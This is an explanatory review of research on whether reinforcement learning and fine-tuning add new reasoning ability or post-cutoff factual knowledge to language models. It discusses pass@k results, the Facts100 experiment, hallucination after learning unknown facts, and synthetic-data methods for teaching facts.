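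### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Repeated attempts test more directly whether training teaches a model something new or elicits what it could already do. If a base model fails at a problem hundreds of times and the trained model solves it, training has probably added something. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

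In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues applied this test to models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The training raised accuracy on the first attempt, but the base model could already produce the reasoning paths that training made more likely. The range of problems the model could solve often narrowed as training went on.

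Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how such narrowing can happen. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

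More recent evidence on released models points the same way. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 of these models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models their developers had started from. On physics and maths problems, the gains came from finishing within the token limit and getting the right answer more reliably. The trained models rarely solved a problem that the starting model had failed eight times. This result is more striking because a starting model is likely to fail more problems in eight attempts than in 256, which leaves the trained model more chances to solve something new.

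A few supervised examples can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, then applied reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 on three maths tests rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Several of the five models had already been post-trained, so not all were strictly base models.

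The result doesn't fully support either side. The models learned to solve problems they had failed to solve in 256 attempts, which suggests that fine-tuning taught them something new. But they needed only about 60 worked solutions, fewer than a tenth of the 1,000 examples used in LIMA, so they may already have had much of the ability.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar pattern in small models on artificial tasks. Some models could carry out every step reliably, yet reinforcement learning could not teach them to combine the steps, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made large gains possible. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches or amplifies depends on what the base model can already do.

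In the artificial setting of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), training led the model to discover a new action when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success was above a threshold. Below that threshold, training only strengthened existing behavior. Near it, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows if the reward is correct and dense (given frequently rather than only once at the end). The limits that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come more from current training methods than from reinforcement learning itself.

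Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacks. This training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method used in the 2024 study, so SFT may well be able to teach new reasoning. GSM8K is a poor test of this, though, because the base model can already solve more than half of the problems with a few examples in its prompt.

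## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge from after the training cutoff

It is hard to tell whether a reasoning skill is new to a model. It should be easier to tell with a fact about a recent event, because a model can't have read about events after its pre-training text ends. Raghavendra and colleagues relied on this in their third experiment, which tested whether a model can learn new facts and then use them.

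### The Facts100 experiment

"Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" uses a dataset called Facts100, which contains 100 news events from after March 2023, the training cutoff of Llama-3-8B. The events cover entertainment, sports, business, politics and science. Each event comes with a direct question and a multihop question.

One event is that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question is which artist had the most streamed song, and the multihop question is who that artist's father is. Getting from the song to Billy Ray Cyrus takes only one new fact, since the model could have learned who her father is in pre-training.

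The experiment compared two starting models: the Llama-3-8B base model and a "post-trained" version of it, fine-tuned on the older multihop questions from the first experiment. This dataset, SubQA, contains no news from after the cutoff. The researchers changed its answers so that each began by recalling a relevant event and then worked through the sub-questions. Two thirds of the training questions were direct questions with a single step.

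They didn't use Meta's own Instruct version of the model, because it refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff.

The researchers gave both models the new facts in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned each model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response. In the second, they put the event in the prompt at test time. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, except that here the prompt always contains the right event.

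| | Base model, direct | Base model, multihop | Post-trained model, direct | Post-trained model, multihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training for reasoning makes a model better both at learning new knowledge and at using it.

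### How much each model gained

The scores give little support to the claim about learning. After fine-tuning on the events, the post-trained model led by 18 points on multihop questions, but it had already led by 15 before. The base model gained 25 points and the post-trained model gained 28. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so this 3-point difference could easily be chance. On direct questions, the base model gained more than the post-trained model (57 points versus 49).

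The claim about using new facts has better support. When the prompt included the event, the base model gained 22 points on multihop questions and the post-trained model gained 44. The difference between these gains is about two and a half times its standard error.

Part of the improvement from fine-tuning probably comes from learning to answer questions at all. When the event is in the prompt, the model only has to find the answer to a direct question in a sentence there, yet the base model answered just 49% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o graded the answers and was told to reject responses that discussed the subject without answering the question. The base model may have lost many points this way.

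A variant with LIMA's data supports this explanation. When the event was in the prompt, fine-tuning the base model on LIMA's chat examples raised its scores from 49% to 58% on direct questions and from 34% to 48% on multihop questions. General chat data therefore closed 14 points of the 37-point gap between the two models on multihop questions, much as LIMA would predict. The other 23 points are better evidence that practice on multihop questions helped.

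### Memorising, storing and reading a fact

The high direct scores after fine-tuning on the events mostly show memorisation, because the direct questions were the training prompts. Both models scored 100% on direct questions when they were fine-tuned on the events and also given the event in the prompt, and Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to memorisation.

When the event is in the prompt, the model uses the fact to answer but has no access to it in the next conversation, so these scores aren't evidence that it has learned anything lasting.

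Fine-tuning does seem to have added some usable knowledge. The best evidence is the multihop score after fine-tuning on the events. The training data didn't include the multihop questions, and the prompt didn't include the event, so the model had to recall the new fact and combine it with an older one. The post-trained model's rise from 27% to 55% is the more convincing result because this model could already lay out an answer. The rise is about four times its standard error.

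Fine-tuning on the events made no difference when the prompt already included the event. The post-trained model scored 71% on multihop questions with or without that fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried continued pre-training, in which the model trains on the text of the events without questions. After three passes, the base model scored 35% on direct questions but only 16% on multihop questions. The post-trained model's score barely changed on direct questions, from 32% to 34%, but rose from 27% to 39% on multihop questions. A model that hasn't learned the facts shouldn't get much better at using them, so some of that rise is probably noise.

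It is also unclear how many of the events were new to the models. The post-trained model answered 32% of the direct questions before it received any new facts. SubQA can't have taught it the answers, so it must have learned them earlier or guessed. "Flowers", for example, came out in January 2023, so a model with a March cutoff could have made a good guess about the year's biggest song.

A fact's date is weak evidence of whether a model already knows it, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) shows. The model in that study answered 53% of questions about household drugs but none of 324 questions about US drug approvals from 2024 to 2026. The training cutoff may not explain this gap, because the model also failed all 14 questions about the company Rocket Lab's missions from before 2024 and didn't know the winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics as far back as 2016. The study therefore tested whether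 the model knew each fact before training. It also asked about better-known facts from the same field, to check that a score of zero didn't come from a faulty prompt.

Even if every event was new to the model, the result would count only against the strict version of the hypothesis, not against LIMA's claim that a model gains its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining. LIMA's version depends more on how hard it is to add facts by fine-tuning and on what happens to the rest of the model's knowledge.

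### Hallucination after fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had studied both questions a few months earlier in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They tested the model on each fact with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

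The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it became less accurate on other questions, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination. A linear formula fits the results fairly well (R² = 0.86):

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the dataset, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The formula gives about 44% for a model that has learned a dataset of known facts and 29% for one that has learned unknown facts instead.

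Stopping training early prevented most of the harm, because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. They conclude that models learn most of their facts in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently, which is close to the view presented in LIMA.

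One possible cause of these hallucinations is that the model also gives newly learned answers to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which the answers a model had just learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

In the Facts100 experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues looked for a different kind of hallucination, in which the model misremembers the new event. Since the answers began by recalling the event, GPT-4o could check that step separately. False recall was a major cause of wrong multihop answers, and the base model still misremembered events often after fine-tuning on them. The post-trained model did so less often. But GPT-4o checked only wrong answers, so fewer answers were checked for hallucinations when a model made fewer mistakes. The experiment didn't measure whether learning the new events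 damaged the model's older knowledge, which is the harm Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Using a stored fact in a second step

The post-trained model's habit of recalling the event first may explain much of its advantage. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but did well if they first wrote out the steps.

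The models did somewhat better when one of the two facts came from pre-training, as in the Miley Cyrus question. On such questions, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% correctly without writing any steps.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a similar gap with real facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before training, their six base models answered at most about 6% of questions on these facts. After fine-tuning, the models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two of them.

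Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised three Qwen models' scores on the biomedical questions from 8–12% to 13–39%, a smaller gain than in the experiment with invented people. The training data may explain the difference. Balesni and colleagues had included worked two-step answers about other characters, while Dai and colleagues trained on single facts and added the instruction only at test time. If so, a model needs practice in writing out the steps, which SubQA gave the post-trained model in the Facts100 experiment.

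Dai and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they suspected that fine-tuning stores new facts where the middle layers, which do much of the combining of facts, can't use them. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of the person or thing in the question from one layer into another. This added no new information, but accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best.

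They then changed the training to pull the representation in a middle layer towards the one in a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% for two Llama models, with no loss of recall.

### Training on more varied text

The closest later parallel to Facts100 is a much larger dataset that Yang, Song and colleagues built for *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026). It has more than 10,000 multihop questions about events in 2024, each with four possible answers. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, all with training cutoffs before 2024.

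| Method | Accuracy on 2024 events |
|---|---|
| No new facts | 28–33% |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 65–75% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | 81–88% |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval here, but the comparison favoured fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the training questions and GPT-4 write the test questions. Both models worked from the same short passages, so some test questions may closely resemble training questions. Unlike the models given retrieved text, the fine-tuned models had also practised choosing among four answers.

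Fine-tuning a model on the plain text of news seems to be a poor way to add facts. In *New News* (2025), Park, Zhang and Tanaka invented 75 news items and wrote five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines an operation called "addiplication" as (x + y)·y, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt, but much worse when they had been fine-tuned on it instead.

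Fine-tuning worked better when the model trained on questions and answers it had written about each news item. For the larger models, this nearly closed the gap in maths and coding. But when the training examples also showed the news before the question, the model learned almost nothing, presumably because it could copy the answer from the news. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also found that models can generalise better from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them, and that adding inferences from those facts to the training data improves fine-tuning.

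The strongest results come from training on very large amounts of text generated from the source documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had a model devise ways of studying each document, such as paraphrasing it or linking it to other knowledge, and then trained on about 4 billion words of the resulting text. In *SPA* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues used seven fixed prompts to rewrite each source many times, for instance as a case study or a teacher's explanation.

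| Test | Before training | After training | Source text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: questions on 200 Wikipedia passages | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Lin and colleagues: obscure Wikipedia facts | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Lin and colleagues: company finance | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia tests, training worked as well as putting the text in the prompt. On the finance questions, which often need further reasoning, putting the text in the prompt still worked much better. Training on repeated copies of the original documents brought accuracy on the obscure Wikipedia facts to only 15.9%.

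Tang and colleagues also tested models on multihop questions about 609 news articles. The score of Llama-3-8B, the model in the Facts100 experiment, rose from 73.2% to 88.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.9% to 86.6%. The high starting scores suggest that the models already knew or could guess many of the answers. The Wikipedia articles probably also appeared in the models' pre-training text, so these studies mostly show that training can make a model retain facts, whether or not it has seen them before.

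This method needs far more text than LIMA's thousand examples. Tang and colleagues used about 120 million tokens for 200 passages, some 4,000 times the length of the passages themselves. With five rewrites per passage, accuracy was 58.2%. Lin and colleagues found that recall dropped when they added more documents. They restored it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in more ordinary pre-training text. Tang and colleagues call their training continued pre-training. If it also counts as pre-training in LIMA's sense, its success is not evidence against the hypothesis.
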